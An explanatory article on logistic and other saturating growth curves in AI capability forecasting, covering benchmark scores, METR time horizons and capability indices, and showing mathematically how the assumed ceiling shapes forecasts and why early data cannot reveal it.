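# Saturating growth curves in AI forecasting and the effect of the assumed ceiling

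## What a saturating growth curve is and what it measures in AI

A saturating growth curve rises faster and faster at first, then slows and levels off at a maximum, called its ceiling. It is also called a bounded-growth curve, S-curve or sigmoid. Epidemiologists use it for the number of cases in an outbreak, and biologists use it for the weight of a growing animal. Some forecasters now use it for the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The main questions there are how high the ceiling is, if AI capability does level off, and whether anyone could know that beforehand.

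Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that every exponential trend eventually becomes a sigmoid but argues that this doesn't tell us when. A good engineer could have worked out the limit on the airspeed record, which stalled at about 3,500 km/h, from the engines. According to the essay, nobody understands AI progress well enough to do the same. Forecasters instead fit curves to past measurements, but two curves that are similar over the past can give different predictions for next year. For example, the bounded curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) stays close to an exponential until mid-2026, then flattens while the exponential keeps rising.

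### The logistic equation

The standard bounded-growth curve is the logistic curve. It solves the equation

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

Here y is the level of whatever is growing, t is time, and dy/dt is how fast y is rising at time t. L is the ceiling. The growth rate k is the proportional growth per year while y is far below L, so k = 0.03 means roughly 3% a year.

The factor in brackets slows growth as y approaches L. When y is tiny compared with L, the factor is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt ≈ ky, which is exponential growth. This is why a logistic curve at first looks like an exponential, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The factor falls linearly as y rises, so proportional growth is 90% of k at a tenth of the ceiling, 50% of k at half the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling.

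The solution of the equation is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point, the moment of fastest absolute growth. On a logistic curve the inflection point always comes at half the ceiling. The yearly gain is the product of a rising quantity, y, and a falling one, the bracket, and that product is largest at y = L/2, where it equals kL/4. From there on the curve repeats its first half upside down, and the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks in the way the level once grew.

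ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) gives the example of a population of one billion with a growth parameter k = 0.03 and a ceiling of ten billion. The population grows by 27 million in the first year. After about 73 years it passes five billion and is growing at its fastest pace, 75 million a year. After two centuries it stands at 9.8 billion. During the first 73 years, growth is accelerating in absolute terms but slowing in percentage terms, from 2.7% to 1.5% a year. On a logarithmic axis, where constant percentage growth makes a straight line, a logistic curve gradually flattens and has no S shape.

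The parameters k, L and t₀ determine the whole curve. Its early part depends mostly on k, and its values far in the future depend almost entirely on L.

Other S-curves have a different brake. The Gompertz curve follows dy/dt = k y ln(L/y), and its inflection point comes earlier, at 36.8% of the ceiling (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718). Tjørve and Tjørve (2017), in *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach*, describe both the Gompertz and the logistic as special cases of the Richards curve, which has one more parameter. One way to write it is

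dy/dt = k y (1 − (y/L)^β)

With β = 1 this is the logistic equation, and as β approaches zero (with k rescaled to match) it becomes the Gompertz equation. Changing β moves the inflection point, which falls at 58% of the ceiling for β = 2 and at 70% for β = 5. *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock* uses β to set the share of adult weight at which an animal grows fastest.

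A forecaster who has correctly identified the inflection point still has to assume a family of curves before estimating the ceiling. If growth is fastest when y is 100, the ceiling is 200 on a logistic curve, 272 on a Gompertz curve, and 143 on a Richards curve with β = 5.

### What people plot against time

The y in these equations can stand for any measured quantity. In writing about AI, it is usually benchmark accuracy, time horizon, a capability index or effective compute.

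A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and accuracy is the share that a system gets right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its ceiling is known in advance, at least approximately. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that faulty questions can hold the best attainable score below 100%, and that guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. They also note that scores at either end of the range don't show which model is better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, and the much earlier GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

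The time horizon has no such upper end. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, devised it to put weak and strong systems on one scale that people can interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of them and estimated the rest, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted this formula to each system's successes and failures:

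probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and h is the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, h is about 4 minutes.

The formula is a logistic curve that describes how one system's success falls as tasks get longer, and it does not involve calendar time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that METR's calculation does not use release dates. Any trend in METR's plot of horizons against dates, exponential or otherwise, therefore comes from the data. The scale has a practical limit, because the longest tasks take 30 hours and longer ones are hard to build. METR's series of points ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

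A capability index is a single score that analysts estimate from a model's results on many benchmarks. The version by Ho and colleagues, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on C − D. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. The index has no maximum, natural zero or natural unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero.

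Effective compute is the only one of the four quantities that measures what goes into an AI system rather than what comes out. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations in a training run by a factor for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the computing power, a run of the same size counts as three times as much effective compute. They usually plot it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Money, chips and electricity limit the available computing power, and some models of AI research also include a limit on how much algorithms can improve.

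### One history, three shapes

A ceiling can belong to the thing being measured or to the scale used to measure it. In a made-up example, a system's ability, a, rises by one unit a year, and each year's system takes the same test, of difficulty d = 5. Its accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and can never exceed 100%. The length of task it can manage, in minutes of human working time, is e^a, which has no upper limit.

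| Year | Ability | Accuracy on the test | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 1 minute |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 26.9% | 55 minutes |
| 6 | 6 | 73.1% | 6.7 hours |
| 8 | 8 | 95.3% | 50 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 99.3% | 367 hours |

Ability rises in a straight line, accuracy follows an S-curve, and task length grows exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 every year. The accuracy column is an exact logistic curve, with L = 100%, k = 1 and its inflection point in year 5. Someone who had only that column would conclude that progress peaked in year 5 and was nearly over by year 10, although the system improved as much in the tenth year as in the fifth. Accuracy slows because the test has a maximum score, and a system that already gets 95% right can gain only 5 more percentage points. Someone who had only the task lengths might make the opposite mistake and see a dramatic acceleration,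 since task length grew by 6 minutes over the first two years and by 317 hours over the last two.

Anyone who knows the ceiling, L, can turn the S-curve back into a straight line. On a test with a maximum of 100%, dividing the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones gives the odds of success, and the logarithm of those odds is a − d, which rises by one unit a year. This method doesn't work for a quantity whose ceiling is unknown. Even on a test, it becomes unreliable near 100%, where a few faulty questions can shift the odds a great deal.

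If ability stops for good in year 8, accuracy stays at 95.3% and task length at 50 hours. The halt appears on both scales, but it is easier to detect in task length. By year 10, the stalled system's accuracy is only four percentage points below that of a system that kept improving, a gap that could be hard to see on a flawed test, while its task length is shorter by a factor of seven. A flattening benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that ability has flattened, and a flattening time horizon would be better evidence if the tasks were long enough to measure it.

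Real measurements partly resemble the example. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, and that a model's time horizon in minutes was close to exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. By that formula, a year's progress multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The formula gives GPT-4, which scored 1.60, a time horizon of a little under 4 minutes. This matches METR's figure, as expected, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data.

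The exponential link between ability and task length is only approximate. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of 228 METR tasks is for AI systems and compared this with the time people need. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. They conclude that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If a system's ability improved at a steady pace, its time horizon would rise quickly where difficulty is flat, without any jump in ability, and would appear to stall where difficulty is steep. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why tasks longer than today's should follow the same logarithmic relationship, so a future bend in the time-horizon trend could come from the tasks as well as from the AI.

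The growth curve of ability has a definite shape only by convention, so it can't serve as the true shape against which to check other curves. Moving the scale's zero or changing the size of its unit leaves a straight line straight. But the spacing of the units depends on the assumption that the chance of success is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty, and a different function could space the units differently and bend the line. A forecast that "AI capability" will level off is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity will level off and on what scale.

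### Origin of the curve

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 to correct Thomas Malthus's account of exponential population growth. According to MacTutor's *Pierre François Verhulst*, other researchers ignored it until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed took it up in 1920. Verhulst's fit to Belgian data put the country's maximum population at 6.6 million, and a later formula with a different term for slowing growth put it at 9.4 million. Belgium had 11 million people by 2015, when Nautilus published *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*

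## How the ceiling and the growth rate determine the forecast

Verhulst's ceiling for Belgium was much too low, but an error in the ceiling takes time to show. The logistic equation gives exact formulas for how much the growth rate, k, and the ceiling, L, affect the forecast at any date.

### Sensitivity to each parameter

Suppose a forecaster knows today's level, y₀, and wants the level y in t years. The algebra is simplest for the reciprocal, 1/y. The logistic equation implies that the gap between 1/y and 1/L shrinks exponentially at rate k, so

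1/y = 1/L + (1/y₀ − 1/L) e^(−kt)

After the first few doublings this is very nearly

1/y ≈ 1/L + 1/E

where E = y₀e^(kt) is the level that plain exponential growth would reach on the same date. Whichever of L and E is much smaller settles the answer. While E is far below L, the forecast stays close to E and the ceiling is irrelevant. Once E is far above L, the forecast is close to L and the growth rate is irrelevant. When the two are equal, the forecast is half of either.

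Differentiating the exact formula and converting the results to percentages gives the sensitivities. A 1% change in L moves the forecast by

(y/L)(1 − e^(−kt)) percent

and a 1% change in k moves it by

kt(1 − y/L) percent.

The ratio y/L is the share of the ceiling already reached, so the effect of L starts near zero and rises to 1%. The effect of k grows at first, because a small difference in the growth rate compounds, and then shrinks toward zero as y approaches L. *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems* (Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger, 2007) gives the same derivatives in absolute units instead of percentages. The paper plots a curve that starts at 0.1, with a ceiling of 17.5 and a growth rate of 0.7, and hardly responds to the ceiling until around its inflection point, shortly after time 7.

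These formulas hold the starting level fixed, which is natural for forecasting because people can measure today's level but can't yet observe a future inflection point. If the forecaster instead fixed the date of the inflection point, a 1% higher ceiling would raise the whole curve by 1%, including past values, and the ceiling would seem to matter equally at all dates. Banks and colleagues call the choice of parameters critical in studies of this kind.

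For a quantity that starts at 1, doubles every six months at first (k = 1.386 a year) and has a ceiling of 1,000, the formulas give these values:

| Year | Level | Effect of a 1% higher ceiling | Effect of a 1% higher growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.003% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.06% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 506 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 7 | 943 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

Sandberg and colleagues say the forecast begins to depend more on the ceiling L than on the growth rate k around the inflection point, which comes at 5.0 years here. If we compare the effects of equal percentage changes in k and L, the switch comes at about 6.6 years, when the curve has reached 90% of its ceiling.

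Comparing equal percentage changes in k and L understates how much the ceiling adds to the forecast's uncertainty, though. A forecaster with several years of data might know k to within 20%, while plausible values of L could differ by a factor of ten or more. If k were 20% lower, the quantity would double every 7.5 months instead of every six. The forecast would fall from 4.0 to 3.0 for year 1 and from 506 to 204 for year 5, but only from 999 to 985 for year 10.

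### Four ceilings compared

The next table keeps the start at 1 and the initial doubling time at six months, and changes only the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Inflection point | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 years | 3.08 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 3.88 | 39 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 3.99 | 60 | 506 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 years | 4.00 | 64 | 929 | 9,906 |
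| None | Never | 4.00 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

After one year, the three highest ceilings give forecasts within 3% of one another. After ten years, each forecast is almost equal to its assumed ceiling, so the growth data barely affect it. With an assumed ceiling of 1,000, for example, the ten-year forecast might be 999.

The timing of the inflection point depends only weakly on the ceiling. The inflection point comes after ln(L/y₀ − 1)/k years, so for high ceilings each tenfold increase delays it by about ln(10)/k, or 1.66 years. Raising the ceiling from 10 to 100 delays it slightly more, by 1.73 years. A forecaster who underestimates a high ceiling by a factor of a thousand therefore predicts the slowdown only about five years too early.

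The ceiling matters to a ten-year forecast if it is below, or not far above, the level that uninterrupted exponential growth would reach in ten years. In this table, that level is about a million, so any ceiling well below a million determines the forecast. With a ceiling of exactly a million, the inflection point comes just before year 10 and the forecast is about 512,000. With a ceiling of a billion, the forecast is 1.047 million, only 0.1% below the exponential. If the initial doubling time were two years instead of six months, uninterrupted growth would reach only 32 in ten years, and a ceiling of 10,000 would make almost no difference.

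### The date of crossing a threshold

Many forecasts give a date instead of a level: the year in which AI systems will manage tasks that take a person a month, for example. Solving the logistic curve for the time at which it reaches a threshold M gives

t = (1/k) ln[ M(L − y₀) / (y₀(L − M)) ]

The formula gives a date only if L is above M. For a threshold of 50, with the same start and growth rate as before, the results are:

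| Ceiling | Years until the level reaches 50 |
|---|---|
| 49 | Never |
| 51 | 5.6 |
| 60 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |
| None | 2.8 |

Forecasts with ceilings of 49 and 51 differ by at most about 4% at any date, but the level never reaches 50 with the lower ceiling and reaches it in 5.6 years with the higher one. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to infinity makes the level reach 50 only 13 days sooner.

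The delay that a ceiling causes, compared with exponential growth, is (1/k) ln[(L − y₀)/(L − M)]. When the starting value is far below both the threshold and the ceiling, this delay depends only on the ratio of ceiling to threshold. A ceiling at twice the threshold delays the forecast by about one initial doubling time, which is six months here. A ceiling at ten times the threshold delays it by about 15% of a doubling time, or roughly four weeks. Two forecasters whose ceilings differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore still roughly agree on when progress will pass a given milestone, provided that both ceilings are well above it.

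The growth rate has a different effect, because every date in the table is proportional to 1/k. A growth rate 20% lower makes each date 25% later, so 2.9 years becomes 3.6. No growth rate gets the level to 50 under a ceiling of 49. When a forecaster draws L at random many times, the share of draws with no crossing date is the probability the forecaster gave to ceilings at or below the threshold.

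For a milestone far below any plausible ceiling, measuring the growth rate k more precisely improves the forecast, while refining the estimate of the ceiling helps little. If the milestone might lie near the ceiling, a better estimate of k can't make the forecast reliable while the ceiling is uncertain.

### Why acceleration counts against a single logistic

Proportional growth is the yearly increase divided by the current level. Dividing the logistic equation by y gives

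g = (1/y) dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)

As long as y is between zero and L, dy/dt is positive and y rises. As y rises, the bracket gets smaller, so g keeps falling, whatever the values of k and L.

On a logarithmic axis, g is the slope of the curve, so a single logistic flattens from the start, though at first by too little to notice. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the current doubling time is 6.0 months at the start, 6.4 months in year 3 and 12 months in year 5. A logistic with fixed k and L cannot produce a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. This matters for METR's data, in which, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole but every 131 days since 2023.

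Gompertz and Richards curves have the same property, since their growth rates also fall as the level rises. A product of logistics has it too, because its growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, each of which can only fall. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proves a related theorem for a product of logistics with evenly spaced inflection points, whose exponential growth weakens as its factors level off one by one. A sum of logistics is different, because a small, fast-growing component can overtake a large, slow-growing one, and the total then accelerates for a while.

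The proof also applies only to the quantity that follows the logistic curve. If the logarithm of effective compute followed an S-curve, effective compute itself could accelerate on a logarithmic axis for years and still have a ceiling.

### Plotting growth against level

The formula for g suggests a simple test, which is to plot proportional growth on the vertical axis against the level, not the date, on the horizontal axis. Exponential growth appears as a flat line, and logistic growth as a straight line that slopes down from k on the vertical axis to L on the horizontal axis. A line that slopes upwards means growth is faster than exponential.

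World population provides an example of the test. *Human population growth*, a chapter of an online ecology text, calculates the growth rate for successive intervals from 1687 to 2010. The rate was 0.5% a year after 1687, 0.6% in the late nineteenth century and 1.1% in the 1920s. It peaked at 2.16% in the five years from 1965, when the population rose from 3.35 to 3.71 billion, and had fallen to 1.2% by 2005–2010. Plotted against population, the rates lie around a rising line up to the mid-1960s and a falling line afterwards. The falling line meets the vertical axis at 3.1% and the horizontal axis at about 10.6 billion. The chapter concludes that the population will stabilise between 10 and 12 billion.

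The biologist Raymond Pearl, who revived Verhulst's equation, fitted logistics to human populations during the rising phase, assuming a slowdown that had not begun. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* that percentage growth was still increasing at the time, and that plotting the data in this form would have shown this.

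The test correctly rejected a single logistic, but it didn't predict the fall in growth rates. Anyone who applied it in 1960 would have seen nearly three centuries of rising growth rates, yet the long decline began within a decade. Rising growth rates are evidence against a single logistic, but not evidence that there is no ceiling or that the ceiling is far away.

Data can also look straight on this plot without following a logistic. In *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025) recommend making the plot before fitting any curve, because it shows where in the data a logistic is a reasonable candidate. They found two nearly straight stretches in world population, from about 700 to 1968 and from 1968 to 2023. Yet Verhulst's equation with the resulting coefficients did not reproduce the actual population.

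The test needs care with AI data because growth rates are calculated from differences between measurements, which magnifies errors. If two measurements six months apart each have an error of 10%, the error in the yearly growth rate is about 0.28, or a fifth of the 1.386 in the example. The growth rate of the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 falls by only 6% in the first three years, so an error of a fifth would hide the decline. A large, lasting acceleration is easier to detect.

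Uneven gaps between measurements cause another problem. The population chapter divides each increase by the starting level and the number of years. For a quantity that doubles every six months, that method gives 200% a year if measurements are six months apart and 300% if they are a year apart, even though the growth rate is the same. Dividing the difference in natural logarithms by the number of years gives 1.386 in both cases. For world population, this correction is minor, lowering the peak growth rate from 2.16% to 2.05%.

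The quantity also needs a true zero, which a capability index lacks. On Ho and colleagues' index, GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but adding 10 to every score would reduce the difference to 9%.

### When the growth rate itself changes

The results so far assume that k is constant. If k varies over time for outside reasons, such as a change in investment, the solution keeps its form, with kt replaced by the integral of k up to time t. This changes when the level reaches a given value, but the level still approaches L as long as the integral grows without limit.

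Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 and k starts at 1.386 and rises by 10% a year, compounded continuously. The level then reaches half the ceiling after 4.0 years, compared with 5.0 years if k stays constant. The forecast rises from 506 to 890 for year 5, but only from 999 to 1,000 for year 10. A rising k makes the level reach any threshold below the ceiling sooner, but the level still never reaches a threshold above the ceiling.

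If k rises over time, proportional growth no longer has to fall. Growth accelerates on a logarithmic axis whenever k's yearly percentage rise exceeds k × y/L. Far below the ceiling, almost any increase in k is enough. In this example the acceleration lasts 2.6 years, until the level is about 6% of the ceiling. For growth to keep accelerating at half the ceiling, k would have to be rising by 69% a year, even if it were still at its initial 1.386. Acceleration therefore rules out a logistic with constant k but is compatible with a bounded curve whose k has been rising.

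A falling k has a more drastic effect, because growth can run out before the level gets near L. If k starts at 1.386 and shrinks continuously at 20% a year, the level would double ten times in total without a ceiling and stop at 1,024. With a ceiling of 1,000 it stops at 506, and with a ceiling of 10,000 it stops at 929. These are the year 5 values from the table of ceilings, since ten doublings at a constant k take five years. Raising L tenfold increases the eventual level by only 84%, whereas with a constant k the eventual level would be ten times higher.

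Exponential growth whose rate k shrinks by a constant percentage each year follows a Gompertz curve, so the decline in k itself creates a ceiling, which here is 1,024. That ceiling depends heavily on how fast k declines. If k shrank by 10% a year instead of 20%, there would be 20 doublings and the level would stop at about a million.

For AI, there is reason to expect k to change, because it combines several sources of growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46% (range 31% to 71%) of the growth in time horizon to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days. It would lengthen further if progress in algorithms depends on more computing power for experiments.

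The ceiling can also change over time. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) describes a 1969 model in which the ceiling itself follows a slower logistic curve. The model's inventors applied it to the population of the United States. Lehman and colleagues discuss a model by Joel Cohen in which growth accelerates for as long as the ceiling rises faster than the population.

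Raising the ceiling can increase proportional growth only up to k, the rate when the ceiling has no slowing effect. For proportional growth to rise by half while k stays constant, the level must already have been at least a third of the way to its earlier ceiling. If a quantity was always far below its ceiling, any large and lasting increase in its proportional growth must come from a rise in k.

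## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The ceiling has little effect on the early part of a saturating growth curve, so it doesn't matter to a short forecast and is hard to estimate from early data. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, a forecaster looking three years ahead doesn't need to know the ceiling, but couldn't work it out from three years of ordinary measurements either.

### Curves that match until they bend

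Sandberg and colleagues write the growth of any S-curve as

dy/dt = k H(y) y

where H, the damping term, is the share of the growth rate k that remains at level y. It is 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve H is 1 − y/L, which starts to fall at once. Other processes may run at full speed for much longer. One of the paper's examples is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

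which means whichever of the two values is smaller. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is more than 1, so H is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to 0.

Suppose two quantities follow this rule. Both start at 1 and double every six months, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. They are identical for the first four and a half years, until they reach 500, so even perfect measurements taken every second during that time could not distinguish them. Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable when even unlimited data of a given kind could not determine it. The ceiling, L, is unidentifiable from data collected before one of the curves bends.

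Few processes have such a sharp corner, but Sandberg and colleagues regard it as a crude approximation to many real cases. They also simulated two epidemics in a population split into group A (10% of people) and group B (90%). In the first epidemic, 30% of group A and 80% of group B are immune, and everyone else becomes infectious a day after catching the disease. In the second, only 10% of group A and nobody in group B is immune, but people in group B take ten days to become infectious. The case numbers match for about 18 days and then diverge. At most 25% of the population can catch the disease in the first epidemic, compared with 99% in the second.

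New technologies may pose the same problem. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if everyone else buys for different reasons, early sales can't be used to estimate the size of the whole market.

Waiting for the inflection point doesn't necessarily reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot four curves that follow the same logistic up to its inflection point at 0.5. After that, the relative growth rate continues to fall with size at the logistic's pace on one curve, and falls 1.5, 2 and 3 times as fast on the others. Their ceilings are therefore 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

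### When the curve is certainly logistic

A forecaster who somehow knows the right family of curves is better off. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) proves that error-free data determine the parameters of several growth models, including the Richards and Gompertz curves and a generalised logistic. This property is called structural identifiability. A model is practically identifiable if noisy data also allow reasonably accurate estimates of its parameters.

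For the plain logistic, three exact measurements at equal intervals are enough. The gap between 1/y and 1/L shrinks by the same factor in each interval, so if a, b and c are the reciprocals of the three measurements,

1/L = (ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b)

The next table applies this formula to the example with a ceiling of 1,000. It shows the calculated ceiling when all three measurements are exact and when the middle one is off by 1%.

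| Measurements taken in | All exact | Middle one 1% too high | Middle one 1% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0, 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 315 | No ceiling |
| Years 0, 2.5 and 5 | 1,000 | 979 | 1,022 |

The level rises by a factor of 3.99 in the first year and 3.95 in the second. With data from only those two years, the ceiling has to be estimated from that 0.9% difference. A measurement error of 1% can triple the apparent slowdown, or turn it into an acceleration that no logistic can fit. By year 5 the level has reached half the ceiling, and the slowdown is much larger than a 1% error. Even then, a 10% error in the middle measurement would give a ceiling of 844 or 1,340, depending on the error's direction.

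Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down a parameter. For the ceiling L, it is the square of the change in the level y per unit change in L, divided by the variance of the measurement error. On a logistic curve, after the first few doublings, y changes by about (y/L)² per unit of L. If errors are the same absolute size at every level, an observation at a tenth of the ceiling therefore gives a ten-thousandth as much information about L as one near the ceiling. If errors are a constant percentage of the level, it gives a hundredth as much. Both figures assume the forecaster knows the growth rate k and the starting level.

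Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation of this kind from *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models* (Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues, 2018). In a sigmoid growth model, early data were sensitive to the growth rate k and largely insensitive to the ceiling L. After the inflection point, new data helped to determine L but not k.

Data from beyond the inflection point can still leave the ceiling uncertain if the early data are poor. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2022) simulates coral regrowing on a reef, with a ceiling of 79.7% of the area. The simulated data consist of 30 measurements, half at 2.7 years, when coral covered about 8% of the area, and half at 6.8 years, when it covered about 66%. Each measurement had a typical error of 2.3 percentage points. When the growth rate (k) and the ceiling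 (L) were both unknown, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide. An error of 2.3 points is large compared with 8%, so the early measurements left the growth rate uncertain, and a slower curve with a higher ceiling could also pass close to 66% at the later date. Daly and colleagues call this kind of trade-off parameter compensation.

### Fits to simulated data

Simulations can measure the error in a fitted ceiling because the researcher knows the true one. For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis made about 35,000 fits to artificial data. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the same 20% figure with 95% confidence.

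The condition about half the curve is hard to apply because nobody can check whether the data have reached half the ceiling without knowing the ceiling, and the fitted ceiling is unreliable before the bend. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do. In the example with measurements in years 0, 1 and 2, suppose that the first and last are 10% too low and the middle one is 10% too high. The calculated ceiling is then 28, and the last measurement, 14.2, seems to lie just past the halfway point, although the true level is 1.6% of the true ceiling. More measurements make such an error less likely, but the forecaster has no independent way to rule it out.

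Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, tested how results improve as the data extend further along the curve. Cook repeatedly generated 16 points, starting at time −5, from a logistic with k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Data end at time | Share of ceiling reached | Range of fitted ceilings |
|---|---|---|
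| −2 | 12% | Fitting failed |
| 0 | 50% | Fitting failed |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Fitting failed at the halfway point, where the error should be under 20% according to the rule of Debecker and Modis. One likely reason is that Cook's data had errors of a fixed size, whatever the level of the curve. An error of 0.05 is 10% of the level at time 0 but more than seven times the level at time −5, so the earliest points were almost pure noise. The failures also depend partly on the software, which stopped after 800 evaluations of the curve.

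Cook's fits still failed with more early points. A reader who replied to the post applied a Bayesian method, which always gives an answer, to 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. It put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01 with 90% probability, but the ceiling remained poorly determined.

Sandberg and colleagues also used a Bayesian method on the same logistic curve, with errors of the same size. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, the probability distribution the forecaster assigns to each unknown before seeing the data. Their prior made all ceilings between 0 and 2 equally likely. Each trial used five points, from time −5 to time −1, when the level had reached 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) if k was unknown and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) if k was known. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that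 knowing more about the underlying process gives better estimates.

These averages make five early points look more informative than they were. The prior was centred on 1, which was also the true ceiling, so a forecaster without any data would have given the right answer, and the data moved the average estimate away from it. A prior from 0 to 20 would have been a harder test, because its centre would have been ten times the true ceiling. Knowing k removed most of the bias but may not have made individual estimates more accurate. If the standard deviations describe the spread between trials, a single estimate was typically off by about 0.18 when k was unknown and 0.19 when it was known.

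### Choosing between types of curve

All these simulations used the same type of curve to generate the data and to fit them. Forecasters working with real data also have to choose the type. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models from the literature and divided them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. When they tried to identify the right model for simulated data, they found the right class more easily than the best model, and a close fit to past data was not a good enough guide to the choice. Combined forecasts from several models tended to be more accurate than those of the individual models.

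The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve can greatly change the forecast. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic starts at 1 and reaches 31 after two and a half years and 506 after five. A Gompertz curve can pass exactly through the same three points and differ from the logistic by at most about 13% between those points. With errors of 10% per measurement, a forecaster would need many data points to tell the two apart. But the Gompertz curve has a ceiling of about 92 million and reaches 31,000 in year 10, when the logistic reaches 999.

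Averaging the two forecasts would reduce the worst possible error, but the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 16,000, and the geometric average, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, is about 5,600. Neither curve predicts either value.

### Ceilings too low, inflection points too early

After fitting 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data, Modis warned that all fitting programs are generally biased toward a low ceiling, and that noisier data make the bias worse.

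Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, describe the same pattern in studies of how new products spread. These studies mostly used the Bass model, an S-curve in which people adopt a product partly by imitating earlier adopters. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters at the end of the data. The estimated strength of imitation tended to fall as researchers added later data, and it was also lower when the estimated ceiling was higher. A logistic has a similar trade-off. Its proportional growth is k(1 − y/L), so a fit with too low a ceiling needs too high a k to match the observed growth.

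Part of the bias probably comes from how forecasters handle failed fits. In the example with measurements in years 0, 1 and 2, a 1% error in one direction gave a ceiling of 315, and the same error in the other direction gave no ceiling. If forecasters discard fits without a ceiling, or their software rejects them, the remaining ceilings are mostly low.

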